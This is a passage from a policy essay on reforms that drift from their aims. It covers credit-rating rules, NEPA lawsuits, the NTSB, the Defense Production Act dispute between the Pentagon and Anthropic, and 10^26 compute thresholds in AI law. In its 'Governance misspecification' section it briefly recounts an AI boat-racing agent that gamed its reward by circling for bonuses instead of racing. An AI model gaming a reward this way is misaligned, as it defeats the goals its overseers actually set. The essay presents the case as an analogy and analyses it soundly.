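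Rating agencies had recently begun to charge the companies they rated instead of the investors who read the ratings, which gave them a reason to be generous. But Moody's made this change in 1970, too early to explain a difference that begins in 1975. The economists also found no similar effect when they repeated the test with false dates for the rule. However, they compared existing ratings with new ones, and these groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the SEC.

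Their sample also excluded the type of security central to the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Rating agencies had given very high grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, which collapsed when borrowers stopped paying. A federal inquiry, quoted by SEC commissioner Jaime Lizárraga in *Ending SEC Reliance on Credit Ratings* (2023), concluded that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies". That finding leaves open how far the 1975 rule was responsible for the agencies' behaviour. *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) makes the strongest case that the rule was responsible. It argues that because regulations relied on ratings, a rating worked as a kind of licence that gave access to the markets, so it was valuable even if it contained little information. The economic historian Richard Sylla considered the SEC's decision a minor detail in the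 history of the industry.

Congress tried to undo the arrangement in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which ordered federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations. The SEC (2014) removed ratings from the capital rule and let brokerage firms judge the risk of their own bonds under written procedures. One critic had pointed out that firms would have a conflict of interest, and that one might apply a 9 percent haircut and another 15 percent to the same bond. The SEC completed its last removal in June 2023. Partnoy found in 2017 that financial institutions still relied on ratings mechanically.

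Later legislators used the SEC's term directly, so the first two parts of the test are easy to satisfy. The third is plausible, because a rule meant to keep brokers solvent does harm if it makes risky bonds count as safe ones. The fourth is doubtful, because ratings would probably have had some legal force without the SEC. The New York Stock Exchange had used them in its own capital rule since 1939, and bank regulators had relied on them since the 1930s. The 1975 rule added a short list of approved companies, with no published way to join it.

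### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they approve or fund it. Routine actions are exempt from detailed study, while those likely to have significant effects need a full environmental impact statement. The act does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option. Congress wanted officials to know the consequences of a decision before they made it.

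The procedure also produces a long document that opponents can attack in court as incomplete. Much of the evidence on how often they do so comes from *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023), which examined 355 major projects that completed a federal environmental study between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued to challenge 28 percent of the projects that needed a full statement, and 89 percent of those lawsuits included a NEPA claim. Nearly two-thirds of solar projects went to court, compared with 50 percent of pipelines, 38 percent of wind projects and 31 percent of transmission lines.

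Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* covers large wind and solar projects that completed reviews between 2009 and 2023. It gives a lower lawsuit rate for solar, nearly a third, and a higher one for wind, about half. The two studies cover different years and select projects differently. A few lawsuits can also change a percentage a lot when there are few projects. But both studies find that lawsuits against clean-energy projects with full reviews are common.

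The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* found that government agencies won about 80 percent of cases. Non-governmental organisations brought 72 percent of the challenges, and ten organisations brought 35 percent of those. Unsuccessful lawsuits can still cause long delays. In forest management, ten groups filed 67 percent of the challenges and lost 77 percent of their cases, and the cases they lost delayed projects by an average of 3.7 years. Delays to solar and wind farms may be shorter or longer.

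Defenders of NEPA reply that lawsuits are rare. The legal scholar John Ruple calculated that 0.22 percent of decisions under the act end in litigation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* objects that this figure includes routine exempt actions, which almost nobody challenges. Both sides can be right, because lawsuits can be rare overall and still common for large projects. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions, 990 of them routine and ten about large energy projects. If opponents sue over three of the large projects and nothing else, the overall rate is 0.3 percent, but the rate for large projects is 30 percent. Ruple's figure suggests that NEPA is a small burden on most government decisions, but it is little help in judging the risk to a large solar farm.

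A better defence is that lawsuits are only one of several obstacles and do not necessarily stop construction. Bennon and Wilson found that energy sectors with more private money had more lawsuits and cancellations than transport, but also higher completion rates and shorter permit times. In a study of permit litigation, Liu attributes renewable energy's greater exposure partly to unclear legal rules and its need for large sites.

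Presidents can also use environmental review selectively. After Trump declared a national energy emergency in 2025, agencies limited full reviews of some types of energy project to 28 days. Wind and solar projects do not qualify, according to Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*.

Opponents of clean-energy projects use NEPA's procedure directly, but it is debatable whether they use it against the law's aim. A solar farm can destroy habitat, and NEPA is meant to make officials consider such damage. Critics who say the law now works against its aim rely on climate change, which has made failing to build things an environmental harm in itself. Congress was mainly worried about damage from construction when it passed NEPA, so the law's use against clean energy looks more like drift than repurposing. Without NEPA, some plaintiffs would have sued under other laws, such as the Endangered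 Species Act, and we can't tell how many from a count of NEPA claims. NEPA is probably responsible for a good part of the delay to these projects, but it is much less clear that it has harmed the environment overall.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

In June 1972 a DC-10 airliner lost a cargo door over Windsor, Ontario, but landed safely. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, recommended changes to the door. The aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, accepted an informal arrangement with the manufacturer instead of ordering the changes. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

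The National Transportation Safety Board opened in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contained the aviation regulator. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 separated it completely from the department so that investigators would be free to criticise regulators. The board has five members with fixed terms, no more than three of whom may belong to the same party. It cannot write safety rules or fine anyone. It publishes its view of the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, to which the secretary of transportation must reply within 90 days.

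Federal law also bars anyone from using the board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, and American aviation law has included some form of this protection since the 1930s. If a finding of probable cause could decide who pays hundreds of millions of dollars, airlines and manufacturers would have strong reasons to hide information from investigators or fight over the wording of the board's reports. The bar covers the board's analysis and conclusions, but lawyers can still obtain and use investigators' factual reports, which include measurements and descriptions of the wreckage.

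These limits made the board less useful to anyone with another aim. No one can use a finding of probable cause to obtain a tariff, reduce a financial loss, or win damages from a company. NEPA is the closest contrast, because opponents of a project can challenge its review in court by arguing that officials left something out.

The board's record may, however, owe more to conditions in aviation than to legal design. Airlines lose passengers and money after a crash, so the industry shares the board's aim to an unusual degree. Accidents are also visible, and journalists and bereaved families watch the investigations closely. A body with the same legal protections might do much worse in a field where harm is harder to see and companies profit from ignoring it.

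Outsiders can also influence the board. Airlines and manufacturers take part in its investigations because their engineers know the equipment, while the rules exclude lawyers and insurers. Companies that may be at fault can therefore learn about the evidence before the victims' families do. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the board's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. Companies and litigants use what the board produces, but there is little sign that this has made transport less safe, so the case does not meet the third condition of the four-part test.

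### The problem with choosing cases by their outcome

The emergency powers act, the ratings rule and NEPA are well-known examples because something went wrong with them, or because critics say it did. They show that a reform can work against its purpose, but not how often this happens. Suppose Congress and its agencies had created 1,000 procedures since 1970. A historian looking for striking examples of procedures that had turned against their aims might choose the same three whether there were 20 such cases or 400.

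The same selection problem affects explanations of why reforms were turned around. The emergency powers act and the SEC's rule both left an important term undefined, but this is weak evidence that vague wording was to blame. Plenty of vaguely worded laws may have worked as intended, and nobody writes case studies about them. The safety board does little to correct this bias, since it is a single example, chosen because it had gone well.

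Studies of environmental lawsuits show how researchers can partly avoid the problem. The Breakthrough Institute started with court cases, so it could calculate how often agencies won but not how often projects ended up in court. Bennon and Wilson started with projects that had completed a review, whether or not anyone later sued. Even their sample leaves out projects that developers abandoned before the review ended, perhaps because they feared a lawsuit. To estimate how often reforms work against their aims, researchers would need to list every procedural reform from a given period, whatever its later reputation, and follow each one for several decades.

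## The Defense Production Act, from reporting duty to threat

In 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to order AI companies to report on their largest models. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the same law against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, unless it dropped two restrictions on the military's use of them. The link between the two events is weak, although together they look like a case of a safety measure being turned against safety.

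### What the Act allows

Congress passed the Act in 1950 to let the government make private industry produce what the military needed. It originally had seven parts, called titles. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, notes that Congress let four expire in 1953, including those that let the government requisition property and set prices and wages. One of the remaining three, Title III, lets the government pay companies to expand production, through loans, purchases and subsidies.

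Title I contains the powers of compulsion:

- **Priority orders.** The government can make a company fill a defence order before its other orders.
- **Compelled contracts.** The president can require any company he finds capable to accept a contract and carry it out.
- **Allocation.** The president can control how companies distribute materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions. During the Korean War, officials used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers.

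Agencies use priority orders regularly, including for software. In an analysis published on the legal website Lawfare the day after Hegseth's threat, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein described the other two powers as largely untested (*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, 2026). A company that disobeys an order under the Act risks criminal penalties.

Title VII, which contains the Act's definitions and various other provisions, lets the president demand reports and inspect records where necessary to administer the Act or to study an industry's capabilities. Officials can use this power to learn about a company's product, but not to obtain the product or change it.

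The Act's definition of "national defense" has grown since 1950, when it covered military and atomic energy work. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Mahoney and Thelen would call this layering. Presidents then used the wider definition freely. In 2020 Donald Trump used Title I to direct the carmaker General Motors to produce ventilators and ordered meat-processing plants to stay open. In 2022 Biden used the Act to speed up baby formula production.

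### Biden's reporting duty

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report on their training runs and safety tests. It relied on the government's power to obtain information under Title VII of the Defense Production Act.

The most detailed criticism came from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argued that the order "set a problematic precedent" for using the Act to regulate AI. Congress had written the Act to secure supplies of physical goods, and had included the power to demand information for that purpose. Biden also wanted the information for other purposes, including preventing fraud, discrimination and disinformation. Mehra also thought both presidents had already gone too far in using the Act, Trump with the meat plants and Biden with the baby formula.

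This objection is stronger against the order's general aims than against the reporting duty. The duty applied to models that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and a government can reasonably treat those threats as matters of national defence. The Act also expressly allows studies of industrial capability, but a continuing duty to report safety tests is hard to describe as a study of an industry.

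Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the Act allowed it, and so ended the reporting duty after less than 15 months. The revocation did not change the Act, which still gave the president the same powers of compulsion as before Biden's order.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first, but in January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum directing the department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts within 180 days.

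Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday 24 February. He demanded that the company accept the new wording by Friday and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if it did not. By then, other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had also agreed to them for classified work. Anthropic refused on Thursday.

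Hegseth then turned to different laws. On 3 March he formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The designation also barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. These dates come from the later court opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

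The government's main argument, made by Hegseth, was that the military should not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations (Eastman, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*). The argument has considerable merit. Elected officials and courts decide what the armed forces may do, and "any lawful use" leaves that decision with them. If every supplier set its own forbidden uses, officers would have to interpret several private rulebooks in the middle of an operation. An AI company can also alter its software or withdraw access after the sale, which a tank manufacturer can't easily do. The restrictions also affect more than one contract, because other contractors may build Claude into the systems they supply.

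Anthropic answered that it was an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries and had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. "Lawful" is also a weak limit where few laws apply. Rozenshtein blames the dispute on Congress, which has set no substantive rules for military AI, and thinks Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the Pentagon if such rules existed. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from someone else. The Pentagon went further and also restricted its contractors' use of Claude.

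Hegseth took two positions within eight days that are hard to reconcile. On 24 February his position was that the Pentagon needed Claude so badly that it might force Anthropic to supply it, and by 3 March it was that Claude was too risky to keep. They are not quite contradictory, since a military that depends heavily on a product has more to lose if the supplier restricts it. But officials who believed Anthropic might sabotage their systems would hardly want to compel it to provide more software.

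### The two lawsuits

Hegseth had based the designation on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It sued in San Francisco over the law specific to military purchasing. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, allows challenges only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

The early rulings conflicted. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the government's action while the case continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law.

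Lin gave final judgment on 27 August, ruling for Anthropic on every claim except its claim that Trump had exceeded his authority. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against a critic. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. She reasoned in part that the Pentagon had continued to seek work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Axios reported that the government was expected to appeal.

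The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Its decision depended largely on the meaning of a few verbs in the 2018 law, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system in order to disrupt it or deny its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile states and other bad actors. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read "manipulate" as simply to operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" as to decline to grant. On that reading a supplier's motive is irrelevant, and the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority also held that judges owe the Pentagon more deference on questions of national security, and that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion about Claude.

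Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the same list of verbs, together with the law's legislative history, as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She pointed out that the majority's definition makes any contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce contract terms the Pentagon considers too restrictive.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, sided with the dissent. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling turned a protection against foreign cyber-espionage into a potential means of coercing suppliers. CCIA's members sell to the government, so they have an interest in a narrow reading. Still, the word "maliciously" is hard to explain if motive doesn't matter, although the majority could reply that Congress attached it to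 only one item in the list.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. In three major cases since 2018, the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now Anthropic has won in one court and lost in the other, and the loss allows the Pentagon to keep excluding Claude.

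### What the Act could have forced Anthropic to do

Neither court had to decide what the Defense Production Act allows, because the designation did not rely on it. Rozenshtein argued that the answer would depend on whether the government was demanding an existing product on new terms or a new product.

The government could easily have defended a demand for faster access to Claude under Anthropic's usual terms as an ordinary priority order, but Hegseth objected to the terms themselves. The government could say that Claude without the two restrictions was the same product under a different contract, because its weights and abilities were the same. It could then rely on the allocation power, which lets a president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service and that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude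 to anyone.

The Commerce Department's regulations give the company some support. By default, a business may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who refuses its regular terms of sale. But the department can direct otherwise, so this protection depends on the same government that is making the demand. Rozenshtein thought neither side was certain to win, though the broad allocation power arguably favoured the government.

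The government would have had more difficulty if it had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without the restraints it had learned. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Act does not clearly say that a president can demand one. Some federal agencies believe he can, and the demand for ventilators from General Motors is an example. But James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress should have stated such a power clearly. Courts have recently been sceptical of presidents who find large powers in vague wording. The Supreme Court ruled against Trump's emergency tariffs four days before Hegseth met Amodei.

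The government's best textual argument for compelling retraining is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology. The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. But the FBI relied on a general statute about court orders, a much weaker basis than the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows compulsion. Anthropic could also have argued that forced retraining would violate its freedom of speech by making it express values it rejects. American law has not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

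Hegseth does not appear to have carried out his threat. The 3 March determination rested on the two procurement laws. In August, the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reviewed recent uses of the Act, and its examples from Trump's second term involved minerals and energy. Baker observed that "sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage", but here the threat was not enough, and Anthropic refused two days later.

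### Whether Biden's order made the threat possible

Rozenshtein wrote that Biden's precedent "cuts both ways" for Anthropic. Because a president had already applied the Act to AI, the company would have found it harder to argue that the Act did not cover AI at all. But Anthropic could have accepted that Title VII allowed Biden to ask questions and still denied that Title I allowed Hegseth to rewrite its contract.

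This argument is about how a lawsuit might have gone. It does not show that the order led to the threat, and most of the evidence suggests that it didn't. The order came first, so the timing fits, but Hegseth didn't need it. He was probably threatening to use Title I, and his authority would have come directly from the 1950 law, without any definition, report or office from 2023. There is no evidence that he cited the order as a justification. The only connection is therefore that Biden and Hegseth both turned to the same law.

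The government could also have made the threat without the order. Trump had used Title I against General Motors in 2020, three years before Biden applied the Act to AI, and agencies were already placing priority orders for software. Anthropic was selling to the military, so it would have struggled to argue that its work was unrelated to national defence. When the threat failed, officials turned to two procurement laws, and in June 2026 they used export controls against the same company. In the earlier model, q is the chance that a hostile actor would have had the same power anyway, and here it must be close to 1. With q at 0.95 and the same invented values for everything else, the expected harm falls from 9 to 0.45.

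The order may have had a smaller effect that is hard to detect. Government lawyers had treated the Act as a law about AI for more than a year, so it may have come to mind sooner in 2026. Democrats who had defended Biden's use of the Act also had less standing to call it unsuitable for AI. But Republicans had attacked the reporting duty as overreach, and if those objections influenced a Republican administration at all, they should have discouraged a far more coercive use of the same law. An internal Pentagon memo citing the order would raise the grade to cited support.

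Mehra foresaw that the Act could become a way to control AI companies. But the feared result was more regulation of AI, while Hegseth wanted fewer restrictions on a product he was buying. The 2018 supply chain law is a better example of repurposing. Hegseth used it directly, and if Henderson is right about its history, he used it for a purpose Congress did not intend. But it was a cybersecurity law, and Congress did not pass it to make AI safer.

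### Renewal after September 2026

The Act's powers are temporary, and Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. The powers lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, though they can arguably still place orders under existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Congress later extended the powers to 30 September 2026.

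A stopgap funding bill extended the Act again. The Senate text, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and became law on 2 September. The administration was still using the Act in October, when it announced a plan to increase petrol and diesel production. As of early December, the Act remains in force but is due to expire again within days.

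The pending DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April, would extend the powers to September 2031. It would also let a president use the priority powers in Title I only for a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A disagreement over contract terms would not qualify by itself. But a president can declare a national emergency without congressional approval, and presidents have often done so under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977.

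## Compute thresholds

The Biden administration's requirement that developers report AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations ended in January 2025, but the threshold outlasted it. Federal officials put the same figure in an export rule, and legislators in three states have used it to decide which developers their AI laws cover. By late 2026, some of the most capable models fell below the threshold.

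### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is usually estimated as C = 6ND, where C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of words it processes during training). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses two operations to multiply the parameter by an input and add the result to a running total, and about four more to calculate how to correct the parameter.

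A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but only about a third of the American threshold of 10^26. The figures are close to those of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. A developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold with a model of the same size.

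The formula works as written for models that use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only some of them, and for these models N is the number of parameters used for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token needs only 4.5 × 10^24 operations for the same text, which puts it below both thresholds although it is two and a half times as large. The formula also covers only the first stage of training, so developers have to add the compute for later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever worked.

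### How the 10^26 figure spread

Biden's order set the threshold of 10^26 training operations only as a stopgap. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule with the same threshold but never finalized it. In January 2025 the bureau used the threshold again in the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled exports of model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) to much of the world if its training had reached the threshold. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, so the control would have loosened as open models improved.

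The same bureau directly reused the earlier definition for a more demanding purpose. A company that crossed 10^26 had previously been required to answer questions, and would now have to ask permission. But the rule did not clearly work against the order's safety aim, because the order also covered who held powerful models and how they protected them. The bureau could easily have picked another number, so the order probably saved it only some work and some argument.

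Sources disagree about whether the government rescinded the Diffusion Rule or only stopped enforcing it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department issued a press release saying it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. To repeal a published rule, an agency normally has to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The department said it would publish one but had not done so by the end of 2025. It had therefore announced a rescission, but the rule was still on the books and unenforced, so a later government could enforce it without writing a new one.

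In California, the figure first appeared in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that combined it with a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing, among other objections, that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold.

SB 53 almost certainly took its compute threshold from Biden's executive order. Its definition of a frontier model, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, requires "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point ...". Biden's order used exactly the same words. Trump had revoked the order eight months before California enacted SB 53.

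New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, combined the 10^26 threshold with a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million. It separately covered models made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Amendments in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's and kept the 10^26 threshold. Illinois then used the same threshold in SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

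| Text | What passing 10^26 meant | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | The developer had to report to the federal government | None |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Exporting the weights would need a licence | Closed weights, and stronger than the best open model |
| RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | The model counted as a frontier model | Compute cost above $100 million |
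| SB 53 (September 2025) | The developer has to publish a report on the model | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | The developer comes under the state's frontier law | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that AI frameworks had converged on similar duties but still differed in scope, and that American bills often set a high compute threshold. The states copied a high threshold that federal officials had chosen for a reporting requirement, which is a light duty. Setting the threshold too high matters more in a safety law, because models below it are exempt from the safety rules entirely, whereas under a reporting requirement the government only loses some information.

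### How the most capable models came to fall below it

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes data on how the company's models had improved. He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Radar Digital presented the 10^26 figure as the main finding in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

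The figure appears to cover all of a model's training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other late stages. If so, the models are below the threshold under California's counting method, which includes those stages.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26, and that several versions of the mid-sized Opus used less. Nesov based this outside estimate on prices and hardware, and Kaplan's remark about public estimates is a reason to treat it with caution.

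This is drift in Hacker, Pierson and Thelen's sense. The definition of a frontier model stayed the same while developers learned to get more from each operation. Researchers estimate this gain by comparing the rate at which models improve to the rate at which their training compute grows, a method that Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* describes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations this year will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after.

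A sixfold annual gain, sustained from October 2023 to December 2026, would compound to roughly 250-fold. A model trained with 10^26 operations in December 2026 would then match one that needed about 2.5 × 10^28 when Biden signed his order. To track the same level of capability, the threshold would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 operations. The true rate has surely varied from year to year, so these numbers give only a sense of scale.

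Greater efficiency did not have to push leading models below the threshold, because companies could use all of the gains to make models more capable while still increasing compute. They probably do this for their largest models. Most people in 2025 expected the threshold to cover too much. The law firm Orrick's guide to SB 53, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), warned of "scope creep" because cheaper computing would bring more developers over the threshold. Well-funded newcomers can exceed 10^26 while some of the best models remain below it.

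### Which duties still apply

Some duties in SB 53, such as protecting employees who report dangers, apply to a frontier developer as a company, and they continue even if its later models use fewer than 10^26 operations. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and nothing in the definition ends that status when later models use less compute. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic is a frontier developer whatever it does with its smaller models.

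The main duty that attaches to a particular model is the transparency report. According to the National Law Review, a developer must publish one when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under the Act, so it does not require a report, even if it is better at hacking than an older model that requires one.

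The revenue test does not fill this gap, because the $500 million threshold applies only to developers who have already passed 10^26. It determines which of them owe the heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework. A company with $10 billion in revenue whose models all stayed at 9 × 10^25 would owe nothing under either test.

California closes one obvious loophole by counting any later training that a developer applies to an earlier model. If a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then improves it twice, using 3 × 10^25 each time, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

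European law also covers models trained with less compute. A model at 6 × 10^25 is well above the EU's threshold, so the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models apply to it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify that. Anthropic sells Claude in Europe, so EU law probably covers many of the models that California's reporting duty misses. It may not cover all of them. Kaplan, as quoted by backslashN, said that many models used "considerably less" than 10^26, so some could fall below the EU's threshold.

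### Governance misspecification

AI researchers use "specification" for the problem of telling a system what they want from it. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which they assumed it would earn by finishing the race quickly. Points were a poor proxy for winning, and the AI scored higher by driving in circles, hitting the same bonuses over and over, and crashing into other boats.

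*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, applies this idea to legislation. A rule is misspecified when it relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. It is overinclusive if it covers things its purpose gives no reason to cover, and underinclusive if it misses things it should cover. Some error of this kind is acceptable. A speed limit is only a proxy for safe driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily than an instruction to drive safely.

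Laws on new technology are especially prone to the problem, because their drafters have to guess what the technology will become. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 on the assumption that people would soon copy music on digital tape recorders, and it excluded recordings held on computer drives. Less than six years later, in a suit by music companies against the maker of an early MP3 player, a court ruled that the Act did not apply. The court itself said the ruling all but destroyed the law.

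The article's closest parallel to the 10^26 line is the speed threshold that the US government used in the 1990s to restrict supercomputer exports, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept catching up, so officials raised the limit from 195 in 1991 to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000. By then engineers could link cheap machines into clusters faster than most supercomputers. The measure stayed in force until 2006, even though officials could no longer learn much from it about what a buyer could do.

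According to the article, compute thresholds for AI will probably fail in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold, and as algorithms improve, models below it become more dangerous. In the 1990s, officials mostly faced the first problem and could respond by raising the threshold. Kaplan's figures are evidence of the second. Addressing it requires lowering the threshold, which makes the first problem worse.

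### Gaming the threshold

Drift happens even if no company is trying to avoid the law, but a company can also arrange its training to stay below the threshold. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue that laws with thresholds leave open how to count compute, and that developers could exploit this. They propose seven principles for an accounting standard that is harder to game. The standard should also not discourage safety work. If compute spent on making a model safer counts towards the total, a developer just under the threshold has a reason to do less of it.

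Developers can use distillation to stay under a compute threshold. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then uses its outputs to train a student with 2 × 10^25. Both runs contribute substantially to the student's ability, and together they total 1.1 × 10^26 operations. But the student is a new model, not a modification of the teacher, so on a literal reading of SB 53 each model counts separately and neither is a frontier model. The original RAISE Act's clause on distillation would not have covered the student either, because it applied only if the teacher was a frontier model.

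In April 2024, the policy analyst Dean Ball described a broader problem in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Compute is a cost, he argues, and companies try to reduce their costs whether or not a law gives them another reason to. The Dodd-Frank Act regulates banks partly by size, but banks want to grow, whereas an AI developer will always use less compute if it can get the same result. Ball's examples included a model from the Canadian company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year after its release with about one-eighteenth as many parameters, and a Japanese method for merging existing models that needed almost no new training.

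Ball thought this left regulators with two bad choices. If they kept raising the threshold, it would cover only the largest companies, which already tested their models, while smaller companies would soon reach the same capabilities unregulated. If they left it at 10^26, it would eventually cover much of the industry. American legislators have so far left it there. At Anthropic, at least, the result has been nearly the opposite of what Ball predicted, though Ball's reasoning about incentives has held up better.

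Kaplan's figures are poor evidence of gaming because Anthropic already had commercial reasons to train cheaply. Publishing a transparency report costs very little compared with a large training run, so a company would be unlikely to redesign its models to avoid the report. Companies would have more reason to stay below the threshold if legislators attached heavier duties to it, such as audits or a requirement to get permission before releasing a model.

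### The defence of a first filter

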